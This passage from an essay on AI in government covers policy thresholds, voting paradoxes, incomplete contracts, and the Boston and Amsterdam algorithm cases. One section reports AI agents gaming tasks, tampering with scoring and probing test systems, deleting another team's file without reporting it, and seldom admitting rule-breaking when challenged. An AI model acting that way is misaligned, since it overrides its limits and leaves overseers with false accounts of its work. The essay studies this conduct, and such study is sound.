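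Agencies can also make policy when they buy AI systems. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, argue that governments acquire machine-learning systems much as they acquire office equipment, with rules about price and fair treatment of bidders. Someone else has already chosen the product's target, data and threshold, and officials may not know that these were choices. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat them as policy by giving reasons for them and letting the public take part. They also want systems designed to show officials where the value judgments are and let them change the settings. Contractors work on most of the US government's AI systems, so this would affect many purchases.

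Caputo's example of an open decision about a number is the US Environmental Protection Agency's limit for fine particles in the air, which the agency finished revising in 2024. Changing that one number took three years, a 200-page explanation and the processing of 700,000 comments. Caputo thinks this was far too much procedure. But an agency that moves a cut-off inside its software from 0.66 to 0.70 may need no more than an email to the contractor, and the change could matter just as much to some of the people affected.

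### Reporting probabilities and leaving the choice to others

In the 1950s, philosophers of science debated whether experts could avoid value judgments by reporting only how likely things are, a question that also applies to AI systems. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that no evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one inductive risk. It is a problem for anyone who hopes, as Simon did, to leave factual premises to experts and value premises to elected representatives.

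Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists can report the probability of a hypothesis without accepting or rejecting it, and let other people decide what to do. He thought they had to work this way because one finding has many uses. A batch of vaccine might be safe enough for animals but not for children, so no single standard of proof would suit everyone who relied on the test.

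Jeffrey's proposal suits software better than it suited scientists. An economist may be reluctant to put a number on a forecast, but most scoring systems already calculate one and apply the threshold in a separate step. The AMS could have given parliament its estimates and asked where to set the cut-offs.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.7 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.7, and must have decided that the evidence for that hypothesis was good enough. Jeffrey's side can answer that being 70% confident of something is different from accepting a hypothesis about one's confidence. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the report is value-free, because people make judgments long before anyone calculates a probability. The philosopher Heather Douglas made this point in 2000 with studies of whether dioxin causes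 cancer in rats. Pathologists looking at the same rat liver slides disagreed about which ones showed tumors, and how a scientist classifies the borderline slides affects how dangerous the chemical looks.

The Austrian model involved many such judgments. A job seeker's score of 66% meant a 66% chance of three months' work, and a different definition of success would have produced a different number. The model divided all occupations into production and services, which Allhutter and colleagues considered far too crude. *Soul of a new machine* argues that a self-learning system has to force ambiguous cases into some category before it can use them. Achterhold and colleagues also cite German research in which models with similar accuracy had very different effects on women and foreigners. Even if each model's probabilities were reported honestly, the agency would still have to choose which model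 to use.

Jeffrey's proposal can take the choice of threshold away from the expert, and that choice may be the most important value judgment in the system. The expert still makes smaller value judgments in choosing definitions and models, but the people choosing the threshold would at least know about these if they also saw how much the probabilities changed under reasonable alternatives.

### Hard choices

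The philosopher Ruth Chang's work on hard choices gives a reason to doubt that enough careful thought about values would reveal the correct weights. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she argues that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they aren't equally good. She calls such options "on a par".

Improving one option slightly can test whether two options are equal. Suppose the city council finds plans A and B equally good. If they are, cutting five seconds from plan B's wait in the outskirts should make B better. If the council still can't decide, the plans weren't equal, and more precise measurement won't help.

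An objective function can't represent this. A weighted sum ranks A above B or B above A, except at exactly 2.25, where the two score the same. The software will therefore return a definite answer even to a hard choice, and nobody reading the answer can tell that the choice was hard.

In Chang's view, a person facing options on a par can commit to one of them and so help determine what kind of person she is. If a city can similarly commit to being a place where no neighborhood is beyond help, someone must be entitled to make that commitment for it. An engineer does not gain that right by happening to enter a value of 2 or 3. Chang later proposed, in the essay *Human in the Loop!* (2024), that AI systems should leave hard choices to people.

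Other philosophers think that apparent parity is only vagueness in the word "better". The practical problem is much the same on either view, since the reasons still don't determine which option is best. Such cases are hard for software to detect, but the city could do it roughly by giving the software a range of weights that reasonable people hold, say from 1.5 to 3, and having it return the decision to the council whenever the best plan changes within that range.

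### Voting on the weights

If weights are policy, citizens could vote on them, including on how much a minute in the outskirts should count. Each voter would presumably prefer weights closer to her own favorite, and the economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median voter's choice would then beat any other in a head-to-head vote. But 90% of the voters live in the center and may well choose a low weight. The outskirts would then be outvoted, just as they are outweighed in the average. A vote gives the weight democratic authority, but people in the outskirts may also need a constraint, such as a maximum wait.

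When voters must settle several weights, there may be no combination that beats all the others, and the result can depend on the order of the votes. A weight also means little by itself. The 2.25 figure matters only because of the two plans on offer, and a voter who hasn't seen them cannot know whether 2 or 3 better reflects what she wants.

It would be easier to show people the plans. If the council prefers B to A, the software can infer that the council's weight is above 2.25. A few more comparisons would narrow the range, and the software could use the result to assess thousands of plans that the council never sees. This is close to Buterin's idea of having a jury judge a small sample. The method works best when the sample includes the cases where residents of the outskirts and the center disagree most.

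Putting the weights to a vote concedes that they are policy and gives the decision to the people entitled to make it. The division of labor remains, but citizens or their representatives now have to choose the important weights and thresholds as well as the aims. This is more than Christiano's account seemed to require of them, although he did say that citizens should decide the trade-offs.

### Written weights and officials' habits

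Officials make these value judgments too. An adviser at an employment office decides every day who deserves an expensive course, and may favor people who remind her of a relative without realizing it. A formula is easier to examine. Critics could criticize the Austrian model for subtracting 0.14 because they had the number, and Achterhold and colleagues could test the model on people it had never scored. Nobody could examine the habits of a few thousand advisers in either way.

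This is a good reason to prefer a written formula to unexplained discretion, if people can read the formula. The AMS released its first description of the model only on request. Allhutter and colleagues worked out that the full system had 96 models, and the AMS had published the details of very few. Critics also need somewhere to take their complaint. A job seeker who objected to the cut-off could argue with her adviser, but the adviser had no power to change it.

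Sometimes an agency has a good reason for secrecy. If it published exactly what triggers a fraud investigation, some people would learn to avoid the triggers. Loi and Spielkamp argue that an agency can also be accountable to the public indirectly, by opening its system to auditors. The auditors could report whether the agency uses the threshold the legislature approved, without revealing what leads to a high score.

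Like any shared algorithm, a written formula can also spread bias, because a biased weight affects a job seeker at every office in the country. Expressing a judgment as a number can discourage people from arguing at all. The AMS answered complaints about discrimination by saying that the model captured the "harsh reality" of the labor market. This defended the model's predictions, but the complaints were also about how the AMS planned to use them.

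An AI agent that works from plain-language instructions loses most of the advantage of a written formula, because it may weigh the outskirts against the center differently from one day to the next. A written plan would prevent this only if the agent had to follow it.

### Which choices need authorization

A council can't vote on every setting, and most settings don't need a vote. For example, nobody is affected by whether the ambulance software rounds to the nearest second. But people can't reliably tell whether a setting matters by how technical it looks. If plans A and B are the only options, raising the weight from 2 to 3 switches the choice from A to B and sends the ambulances somewhere else, while raising it from 3 to 4 changes nothing because B already wins.

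The city can find out which settings matter by varying each one within a reasonable range, rerunning the software, and seeing whose wait changes and by how much. A choice needs authorization if no law or vote has already settled it and it seriously affects people's lives, particularly if the same people lose each time.

Some important choices are partly arbitrary. No one can show that a cut-off of 66% is better than one of 67%, although a few people will lose a training course because of the difference. The legislature could decide the principle, for example that wrongly withholding help is about twice as bad as wrongly giving it, and let the agency pick the number. Someone just over the cut-off should still be able to ask an adviser to look at her case.

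Authorization also has to keep up with changes to the software. Caputo proposes a "material-model-change trigger", under which an agency would have to go through a legal process if an update to an AI system amounts to amending the rule that the system applies, as it would for any other amendment. To support this, the agency would keep a file on each system recording its purpose, tests and versions. Fixing a crash would not count as an amendment, but retraining the Austrian model on new data might if it moved thousands of people from the medium group to the low one, even if the cut-offs stayed the same.

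Deciding how big a change counts as material is another value judgment. Agencies have a reason to set a high threshold, because it saves them work. The city council could avoid this by setting the threshold itself before the software goes into use. It might, for instance, require a new vote on any update that adds more than a minute to the average wait in any district.

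## Aims that conflict or leave gaps

A city council that sets the important weights itself still has to find out what its citizens want, and their votes may not produce a single answer. Even if they do, the answer won't cover every situation an AI system encounters.

### Majorities that go in a circle

Suppose a city's voters form three groups of the same size, and each group ranks three aims for the ambulance service. One of the aims is equality, meaning that ambulances take about the same time to reach every district.

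| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speed | Cost | Equality |
| 2 | Cost | Equality | Speed |
| 3 | Equality | Speed | Cost |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer speed to cost, groups 1 and 2 prefer cost to equality, and groups 2 and 3 prefer equality to speed. Whichever aim the city puts first, there is another that two thirds of the voters prefer. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

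The city could hold two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining aim. Speed would beat cost and then lose to equality. But if the first vote were between cost and equality, cost would win and then lose to speed. The aim that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes picks the priority, even if everyone votes honestly. A points system doesn't help either, because all three aims tie if a first choice gets two points and a second choice gets one.

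The majority preferences form a cycle: speed over cost, cost over equality, and equality over speed. An objective function can't represent this cycle, because a score that puts speed above cost and cost above equality also puts speed above equality. Whoever writes the function has to overrule one of the majorities, and may not notice. A developer who hears only about the first two results will conclude that speed matters more than equality, although two thirds of the voters rank equality above speed.

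In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem isn't limited to majority voting. With three or more options, no method based only on people's rankings can always produce a consistent group ranking and also meet a few modest conditions, such as not letting one person dictate the result. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, conclude from this that a society must decide collectively which values to pursue, and that some people's values will lose.

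How often cycles matter is less clear. If voters' rankings were random, a large electorate with three options would produce a cycle about 9% of the time. The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that cycles make it meaningless to speak of the will of the people. In 2003, Gerry Mackie re-examined Riker's historical examples and argued that almost none involved a real cycle. If Mackie is right, there is usually a majority priority for an AI system to follow. But much of public policy is about dividing money, and when three self-interested groups divide a sum of money, a cycle is certain because any two of them can always gain by taking from the third.

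### Popular demands that cannot all be met

Citizens can also give contradictory instructions without ranking anything. Suppose the city asks its voters separately whether an ambulance should reach every district within ten minutes, whether taxes should stay where they are, and whether other services should keep their funding. Voters could say yes to all three, but the faster ambulance service costs money, so the city can do only two.

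Suppose a city's voters fall into three equal groups. Group 1 wants faster ambulances and would close libraries to pay for them. Group 2 also wants faster ambulances but would raise taxes instead. Group 3 would leave ambulances, libraries and taxes as they are. Two thirds of voters therefore want faster ambulances, two thirds want to keep the libraries open, and two thirds oppose raising taxes. Each group's plan is workable, but the city cannot carry out all three majority choices together.

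The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit called this problem the discursive dilemma. In 2002 they proved that no voting procedure can always avoid it if the procedure accepts any consistent set of views, counts everyone's views equally, and handles every proposition in the same way. Groups usually avoid the dilemma by giving up the last condition. They vote on some questions first and let the answers settle the rest. If the city votes first on ambulances and taxes, the libraries close, although two thirds of the voters wanted to keep them open. If it votes first on taxes and libraries, ambulances remain slow to reach the outskirts.

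An AI system could help here without making any value judgment. It could search the thousands of pages of a government's instructions for conflicting demands and return any conflict to the council. The danger is that it might drop one of the demands instead.

### Discussion and representation

Discussion can prevent a cycle even if it doesn't produce agreement. If voters come to place the ambulance options on a single scale from cheap to fast, the median voter's choice wins, just as in a vote on a single weight. List and three colleagues studied deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads about an issue and discusses it. They reported in 2013 that participants' rankings fitted a single scale better afterwards, mostly on issues that had received little public attention.

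Someone still has to suggest the scale, and a moderator who presents the question as a choice between speed and cost makes it easier to settle partly by leaving out equality. Discussion would help less with the three groups divided over libraries and taxes, because they already understand that their demands conflict and disagree about which one to give up.

Elected representatives are better placed to deal with contradictions, because a budget has to add up and the same people vote on all of it. But a council's preferences can form the same cycle as its voters', and then the mayor or a committee chair who controls the agenda may decide the outcome. This is easier to defend than letting a developer decide. No ranking has full majority support, so it matters a good deal that voters can vote out whoever breaks the cycle. In Christiano's account, citizens are supposed to settle the trade-offs,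 but they could accept this arrangement as long as they can see who made the decision.

### Instructions as incomplete contracts

A council that can break a cycle it knows about still can't vote on cases nobody has imagined. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this problem to incomplete contracts, which economists and lawyers have studied for decades. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation. People can rarely write one because they don't foresee everything, have limited time for drafting, and care about some things that a court can't verify.

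People drafting a contract sometimes leave gaps deliberately because they expect to know more later. Legislators also leave gaps to avoid settling a disagreement. A bill that promises "fair" access to ambulances may pass only because each party expects the word to mean something different. An AI system carrying out that law would have to take a side.

To show how people cope with gaps, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because it is rewarded only for moving boxes. A human mover with the same contract walks around the vase. Custom and law add unwritten terms to her contract, and she expects to pay for the damage or lose her reputation if she ignores them. A rule against breaking things wouldn't be enough, because nobody would care about the vase if the boxes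 held equipment for trauma patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think AI systems need a way to consult the norms around them.

Today's language models have learned from so much text that most would avoid knocking over a vase without being told to. Politics is harder because people often disagree about what the stated aim leaves out. For example, there is no custom for how long a village may wait so that a city can have faster service.

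Whoever decides the unforeseen cases has power that the contract does not specify. One result in contract theory is that control should go to the party whose decisions in those cases most affect the joint profit. If that party is the agent, the owner may do best to sell the agent the business. Applied to government, the rule would give a sufficiently competent AI system control of the city. But the rule was meant for firms, which aim for profit, and it leaves out any right that citizens have to decide for themselves.

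The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the capacity to put a choice into effect. A council that never hears about a gap in its aims keeps formal authority over ambulances, but the software has the real authority.

### Meeting the target and missing the point

When an aim leaves a gap, an AI system may fill it by satisfying the aim's literal wording. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention an early example in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game. The system learned to spin in circles, hitting the same targets over and over, and never finished the race.

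Officials do this too. The British government once told ambulance services in England to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that some services altered their records to make late arrivals appear on time.

Cheating by AI agents is now measured regularly. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The individual figures are uncertain (Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%), but the gap between the best and worst models is too large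 for such a margin to explain.

In one run, an agent was told to free up space in a file store that several software teams shared. It met this instruction by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and it didn't report the deletion. An agent that improved a city's average response time by abandoning one village without telling anyone would be making the same kind of mistake.

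But Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers tampering with the scoring software and crossing boundaries, which are closer to disobedience than to a literal reading of an unclear request. The scenarios give agents opportunities to cheat, so the rates don't predict how often an agent would cheat in a government office. They do show that an agency's choice of model could matter more than the wording of its instructions.

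Better wording helps only up to a point. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an experiment by the security company Dreadnode in which 22 models attempted 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. The models cheated 33.0% of the time when the instructions didn't mention cheating, and 8.5% of the time under the strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant failure. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning. Some of the remaining cheating also changed form, with models searching the web for solutions less and probing the test's own computer systems more, so the list of forbidden methods was also an incomplete contract.

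Waiting for more capable models may not solve the problem. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, the institute found no link between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and suspected that the cheating came from how developers train models. When users challenged the models about breaking the rules, fewer than half of the answers admitted this was wrong. A council therefore can't rely on asking the agent whether it kept to the spirit of the instructions.

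A less obvious remedy, from contract theory, is to put less weight on what is easy to measure. Schools that pay teachers by test scores get more test preparation and less of what the tests don't measure, so a fixed salary can be better. A city might likewise put less weight on ambulance response times to protect things like the care that crews take with a frightened patient.

### Values left over from training

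A system can also fill a gap with whatever priorities it acquired in training. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) tested this by asking four models to divide a national social budget. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4, all some way behind the current best. Each received the same request six times for Spain and six times for Germany, which made 48 budgets in total. The request gave the total budget, described problems such as Spain's housing crisis and aging population, and asked for percentages across 12 areas of spending, but it didn't say which problems mattered most.

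On average, the models allocated 15.3% of the Spanish budget and 14.1% of the German budget to pensions and older people, while European governments spend roughly 40% to 45% of their social budgets on them. The models allocated about four times the usual share to housing and about twice the usual share to employment.

The models also differed from one another. For Spain, GPT-4o put 7.9% of the budget into pensions and Claude put in 25.6%. On a budget of $390 billion, about $69 billion a year in pension spending would depend on which company had won the contract. Grok spread money widely, while Claude concentrated it. Only Claude changed its budget much between the two countries.

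These results don't show that the models were wrong. Existing budgets reflect old political bargains, and someone who has just read about a housing crisis might well spend more on housing. The comparison also exaggerates the gap, because the 12 areas include education and the environment, which the European figures leave out, though that probably can't explain a difference of nearly three to one. A human official would have started from the pensions that the state has already promised to people who can no longer go back to work. The request didn't mention those promises, and the models mostly overlooked them.

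In *Street-Level AI* (2025), language models ranked homeless people by their need for help. Their rankings had almost no correlation with official scores, or even a negative one, and predicted who had actually received help less well than those scores did. Official scores can be unfair, so disagreeing with them isn't always a fault. But the scores are a policy that somebody adopted, unlike the models' rankings.

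*Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025) compared advice on social security in China from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1's recommendations were more comprehensive and feasible, and took more account of local conditions. The study suggests that training data from the region explains the difference, but other explanations are hard to rule out with only two models. In the budget experiment, the two most similar models were DeepSeek and the American Claude, so buying a domestic model does not guarantee that its advice will reflect domestic priorities.

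A human reviewer might not correct for any of this. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán cite 2024 experiments by Fisher and colleagues, in which people divided a budget among four areas of government before and after talking to a politically biased model. Their budgets moved toward the model's position, even when that position conflicted with their original views. Knowing more about AI reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

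### Systems that ask

An obvious reply is that a system should ask when its instructions don't cover a case. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss designs in which an agent treats its objective as an estimate of what people want, and so has a reason to seek human input that would improve the estimate. They also suggest that willingness to ask might reveal which systems to trust, because a system whose aims differ from ours loses more by being overruled. Counting the questions wouldn't be enough, because a badly aligned system could ask constantly about matters where it expects to agree with us, and act alone on the rest.

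A system that gives consistent answers is a harder problem. The share GPT-4o gave to Spanish pensions varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.35 percentage points. A safeguard that looked for answers that varied between runs would have found little, although the four models disagreed widely with one another. Comparing the models would have exposed that disagreement, but not the low spending on pensions that they had in common.

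Asking also raises the question of who should answer. A duty manager can reply in a minute but has no authority to set policy, while a council has the authority but meets only once a month. An ambulance service can't stop in the meantime, so the system needs a default, and defaults tend to persist. In contract law, the terms of the first agreement shape later bargaining over a new one. Similarly, residents who have had a nearby ambulance for six months will fight to keep it, so the council will no longer be deciding from scratch. And if the voters' preferences form a cycle, asking them again will produce the same cycle.

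### Letting the public write the defaults

If a model will fall back on some set of values, the public could help choose them. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, builds on Anthropic's method, in which a model learns to criticize and revise its own answers according to a written list of principles. He thinks a company should not write that list for everyone. Citizens would draft it through public hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations, and every leading model in the country would have to be trained on it. He also wants AI courts to decide what the principles mean in particular cases, which would provide examples for training.

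Abiri calls the proposal a thought experiment because it assumes that AI will transform power relationships and that training on written principles works as developers say. The second assumption looks doubtful given the cheating rates. He also accepts that a public list of principles would do little to explain why a model made a particular decision.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried this division of labor on a small scale in 2023. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles online and voted on one another's, and Anthropic trained a model on those with broad support. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, found the results too vague to guide a model. Participants agreed that AI should "always do the right thing" and be fun. They also wanted it to remain unbiased and to actively correct historical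 injustices. Many people would think those last two aims conflict, and the list did not rank them.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried to do better in a study of 500 Americans, using three divisive questions, including a request for advice about abortion. A chatbot interviewed each participant about what mattered in that situation. Participants then compared pairs of the resulting values and said which was wiser. About 89% felt that the process had represented them well, and a similar share thought the outcome fair even if their own value wasn't ranked highest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had identified these people as experts.

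This is encouraging, but a model can give different people different advice, while a city can have only one plan for its ambulances. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that their method works less well when one side must lose. They also left training a model for later. Comparisons between pairs of values can form a cycle, as votes can, so the method would need a rule for breaking cycles, and someone would have to choose that rule.

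A public constitution would also have to be compatible with elections. Suppose one assembly writes that a model should favor the worst-off when its instructions don't settle a question, and voters later elect a government that promised to put economic growth first. If the new government can rewrite the principle, whoever won the last election controls the model's defaults. If it can't, the assembly's principle will continue to guide how the model fills gaps in laws that the assembly's members never saw.

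## Why citizens care which means are used

Even a system that asks about every gap in its instructions may achieve a city's aims in a way its citizens reject. People often agree with the purpose of a policy, accept that it would work, and still don't want it.

### Four grounds for objecting

A means can wrong someone no matter what it achieves. In 1957 the philosopher H. J. McCloskey imagined a sheriff who could prevent deadly riots by framing an innocent man. On Immanuel Kant's theory, this would be wrong because the sheriff would be using the man merely as a means to other people's safety. In 1974 Robert Nozick distinguished a constraint against such acts from a goal of minimizing them. A system told to minimize wrongful convictions might frame one person to prevent two wrongful convictions elsewhere, but a system with a constraint against framing people would not.

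The choice of means also determines who bears the burden. A city can reduce its water use by raising the price, which is hardest on poor households, or by banning lawn sprinklers, which affects only people with lawns. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that adding up everyone's gains and losses ignores that they happen to different people. Someone who wants the city to save water can still complain that the burden falls on her.

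A policy can express an attitude too. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholar Richard Pildes argued in 2000 that the state can wrong people by expressing contempt for them, even without harming them materially. In a 1998 example from Jonathan Wolff, people who claim unemployment benefit when jobs are plentiful may have to prove that nobody will hire them. Even if the test is accurate and the money arrives on time, claimants have had to tell an official that they have no skills anyone wants.

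People also value having a say. T. M. Scanlon pointed out in 1988 that a man may want to choose his wife's anniversary present himself even if someone else would choose better, and that taking a choice away from people can imply they aren't competent to make it. In a 1990 experiment by the psychologist Allan Lind and two colleagues, students thought a work target was fairer if they could comment on it, even when they knew the decision was already final. They thought it fairer still if their comments came before the decision. So they seem to have valued both being heard and having influence.

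### School start times in Boston

In 2017 Boston's public schools used an algorithm to choose new start times. The district had announced that it wanted teenagers to start later, because early starts cut into their sleep, and younger children to get home before dark. It also wanted to give priority to medically fragile students, share the inconvenient times more fairly among racial groups, and spend less on buses. According to Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018), the district said it had spent 18 months consulting the public and held 17 meetings.

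This is a hard problem because one bus can serve a school that starts at 7:30 and another that starts at 8:30, so the cost of changing one school's start time depends on when the others start. In *From School Buses to Start Times*, Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) describe a program that works out several possible sets of routes for each school and then combines them to use as few buses as possible. They used its results to estimate the cost of busing for each pair of schools at each pair of start times. A second program then changed start times for a few schools at a time, looking for schedules that did better on cost and the other goals.

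The schedule did very well on most of these goals. The share of secondary students starting after 8 a.m. would have risen from 27% to more than 94%, and the share of elementary students leaving after 4 p.m. would have fallen from 33% to 15%, according to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017). The school committee approved the plan unanimously on December 6. The plan gave new times to 105 of the city's 125 schools and shifted the schedules of 17 elementary schools by two hours or more.

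Many of the youngest children would have had to get up much earlier. *BPS Parent*, a newspaper column by the parent Roy Lincoln Karp, pointed out that the number of elementary schools starting at 7:15 would have risen from 6 to 29. GBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017) reported that 10% of white and 31% of Black elementary students started before 8 a.m. before the change. Under the plan, just under half of each group would have done so, which would have made early starts more equal but also more common among Black children.

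Parents' first complaint was about the burden. Younger children who finish early need after-school care, which at one school cost $325 a month per child. The district's analysis had found no link between the time changes and race or income, but the same change can be inconvenient for one family and unaffordable for another. The Boston NAACP, a civil rights group, made this argument about parents of color in low-wage jobs with fixed hours.

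Other complaints were about how the district had treated people. One mother told the school committee that it had asked parents what they wanted and then "went ahead with what you wanted". The advisory council for parents of children in special education had learned of the policy two days before the announcement. A group of parents and students wrote in the Bay State Banner's *BPS start time process showed little respect for parents students* that the discussion should have started from respect for families.

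On December 22 the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the plan. His letter, printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, said that the schedule would have achieved the goal of supporting students' academic success but caused families more disruption than the district had intended.

The protests don't show that most families opposed the plan. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Joi Ito recalls helping write a newspaper article against it and later having doubts. The researchers showed him a photograph in which nearly all the protesters were white, though only about 15% of families in the school system were white. He thinks the families who would have benefited probably paid less attention. But the NAACP also opposed the plan, which makes it hard to dismiss the complaints as a defense of privilege, and nobody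 put the schedule to a vote.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam was much more careful. When people apply for welfare there, city staff pick out doubtful applications for investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit homes. The city built a model called Smart Check to pick out these applications instead. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of cases, and reduce bias. Bias was an urgent concern because the Dutch tax authority had falsely accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud.

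The model described in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* used 15 facts about each applicant and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The city had to decide what counted as fair, and it chose to equalize the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. In the first tests, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The engineers changed how much different past cases counted in training, and the gap nearly disappeared.

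The city also consulted a council of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups, which advised it on welfare. The team explained the model to the council in late 2021, and in March 2022 the council told the city to stop. The council thought it was discriminatory to treat a person's year of birth as a sign of possible fraud. It also thought that processing so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregular applications was disproportionate, and that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without democratic control.

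The city removed variables that might discriminate, took more care with personal data, and kept running the searches. This answered the complaint about birth years, but removing variables can't satisfy someone who thinks the city shouldn't search applicants' data this way at all.

Smart Check then screened real applications in a 2023 pilot. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. But Lighthouse Reports, which had the city run its tests on the pilot data, found that investigations had mostly increased and that the chance of finding a problem had barely changed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch citizens were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-citizens. The city's claim of better performance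 is hard to check because the model entirely replaced the old method during the pilot, leaving nothing to compare it with.

In November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a researcher advising the project, recommended ending it, and the responsible alderman stopped it that month because the city couldn't be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024. The alderman's reason doesn't settle whether Amsterdam would have used a fair version, which the claimants' council might still have opposed. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) warns American states not to follow the same order, working out how to use AI before deciding whether to use it.

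### What surveys find

The people who protest or sit on councils are unusual, so surveys are a better guide to what most citizens think. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,198 people in Britain, with predictions and methods published in advance. Each person read descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions. In some, officials did the work, and in others, AI did routine tasks with clear benefits.

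Reading about beneficial AI raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale (0.36 standard deviations). It also increased the sense that people were losing control over government decisions, by 0.25 standard deviations. Some participants read an extra paragraph warning that the government might come to depend on AI, that its decisions might be hard to challenge, or that nobody might be able to see how it reached them. Compared with participants who read about human officials, those who read any one of these warnings had a stronger sense of lost control, by 0.84 to 0.89 standard deviations, and trusted the government less.

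The smaller effect is more informative because people felt less in control even when they had read only good things about AI. The larger effects are harder to interpret because nobody read a warning about human officials, who can also be impossible to understand or challenge. Some of the reaction may therefore be to bad news about government in general.

In *Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence*, Schiff, Schiff and Pierson compared three complaints about government software. In 2019 they asked 1,460 American adults, recruited online, about software that assessed risks to children or decided who could await trial without bail. Learning that the software was biased lowered people's ratings by about a third of a standard deviation, and learning that officials couldn't explain its recommendations lowered them by roughly a fifth of a standard deviation.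 The loss of human contact had the smallest effect, which on most measures was too small to distinguish from chance. Liberals and conservatives ranked the three problems in the same order.

This suggests that people mind an unfair burden more than they mind dealing with a machine. A nationally representative survey of American parents, published by Johnson and Zhang in 2025, is consistent with this. Parents thought an algorithm was a fairer way to allocate scarce school tutoring than the traditional alternatives, which included lotteries and professional judgment. Boston's parents might have felt differently about an algorithm that gave them something extra instead of changing their morning schedules.

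### Citizens who would rather not be involved

Perhaps most people don't want a say. The political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argued this in *Stealth Democracy* (2002), using focus groups and a 1998 national survey of about 1,300 Americans. Nearly a third of survey respondents agreed that government would run better if independent, unelected experts made the decisions instead of politicians or the people. A large majority wanted officials to stop talking and act. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse concluded that many Americans dislike political debate and would happily leave it to others.

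These people still cared how government made its decisions. They wanted to know that the people in charge weren't enriching themselves, and to be able to step in if something went wrong. Many also believed that Americans broadly share the same goals and that honest people would quickly see how to achieve them, so they took disagreement as a sign of selfishness. Someone who thinks this way might welcome an AI system because it has no career to advance, but she might change her mind after learning who built it.

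Other research suggests that the kind of politics on offer puts people off. Michael Neblo and colleagues reported in 2010 that Americans who were fed up with ordinary politics were often the most willing to have a serious discussion with their member of Congress. Either way, citizens who give up their say on most decisions can still care about one that affects them, as Boston parents did in December 2017, though few would have wanted a seat on a bus-scheduling committee before then.

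### Writing valued means in as constraints

A defender of the division of labor can accept all of this and ask citizens to state which means they won't tolerate, which the system would then treat as constraints. Ito notes that the researchers in Boston could have added limits to prevent extreme cases, such as schools that finished at 1:30 p.m. During the dispute, city councilor Michelle Wu proposed that no school's schedule should move by more than an hour from one year to the next.

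This works well for means that treat people unjustly regardless of what they achieve. Constitutions already list such means, and a ban on convicting people known to be innocent doesn't need updating for each new policy. It also works for measurable burdens, such as lost time or money.

The city could forbid home visits without specific evidence, but a requirement about attitudes, such as "don't treat claimants as suspects," is harder to turn into a formula, because whether a check is insulting depends on who has to undergo it and why. A request for bank statements may seem less insulting if every applicant receives it.

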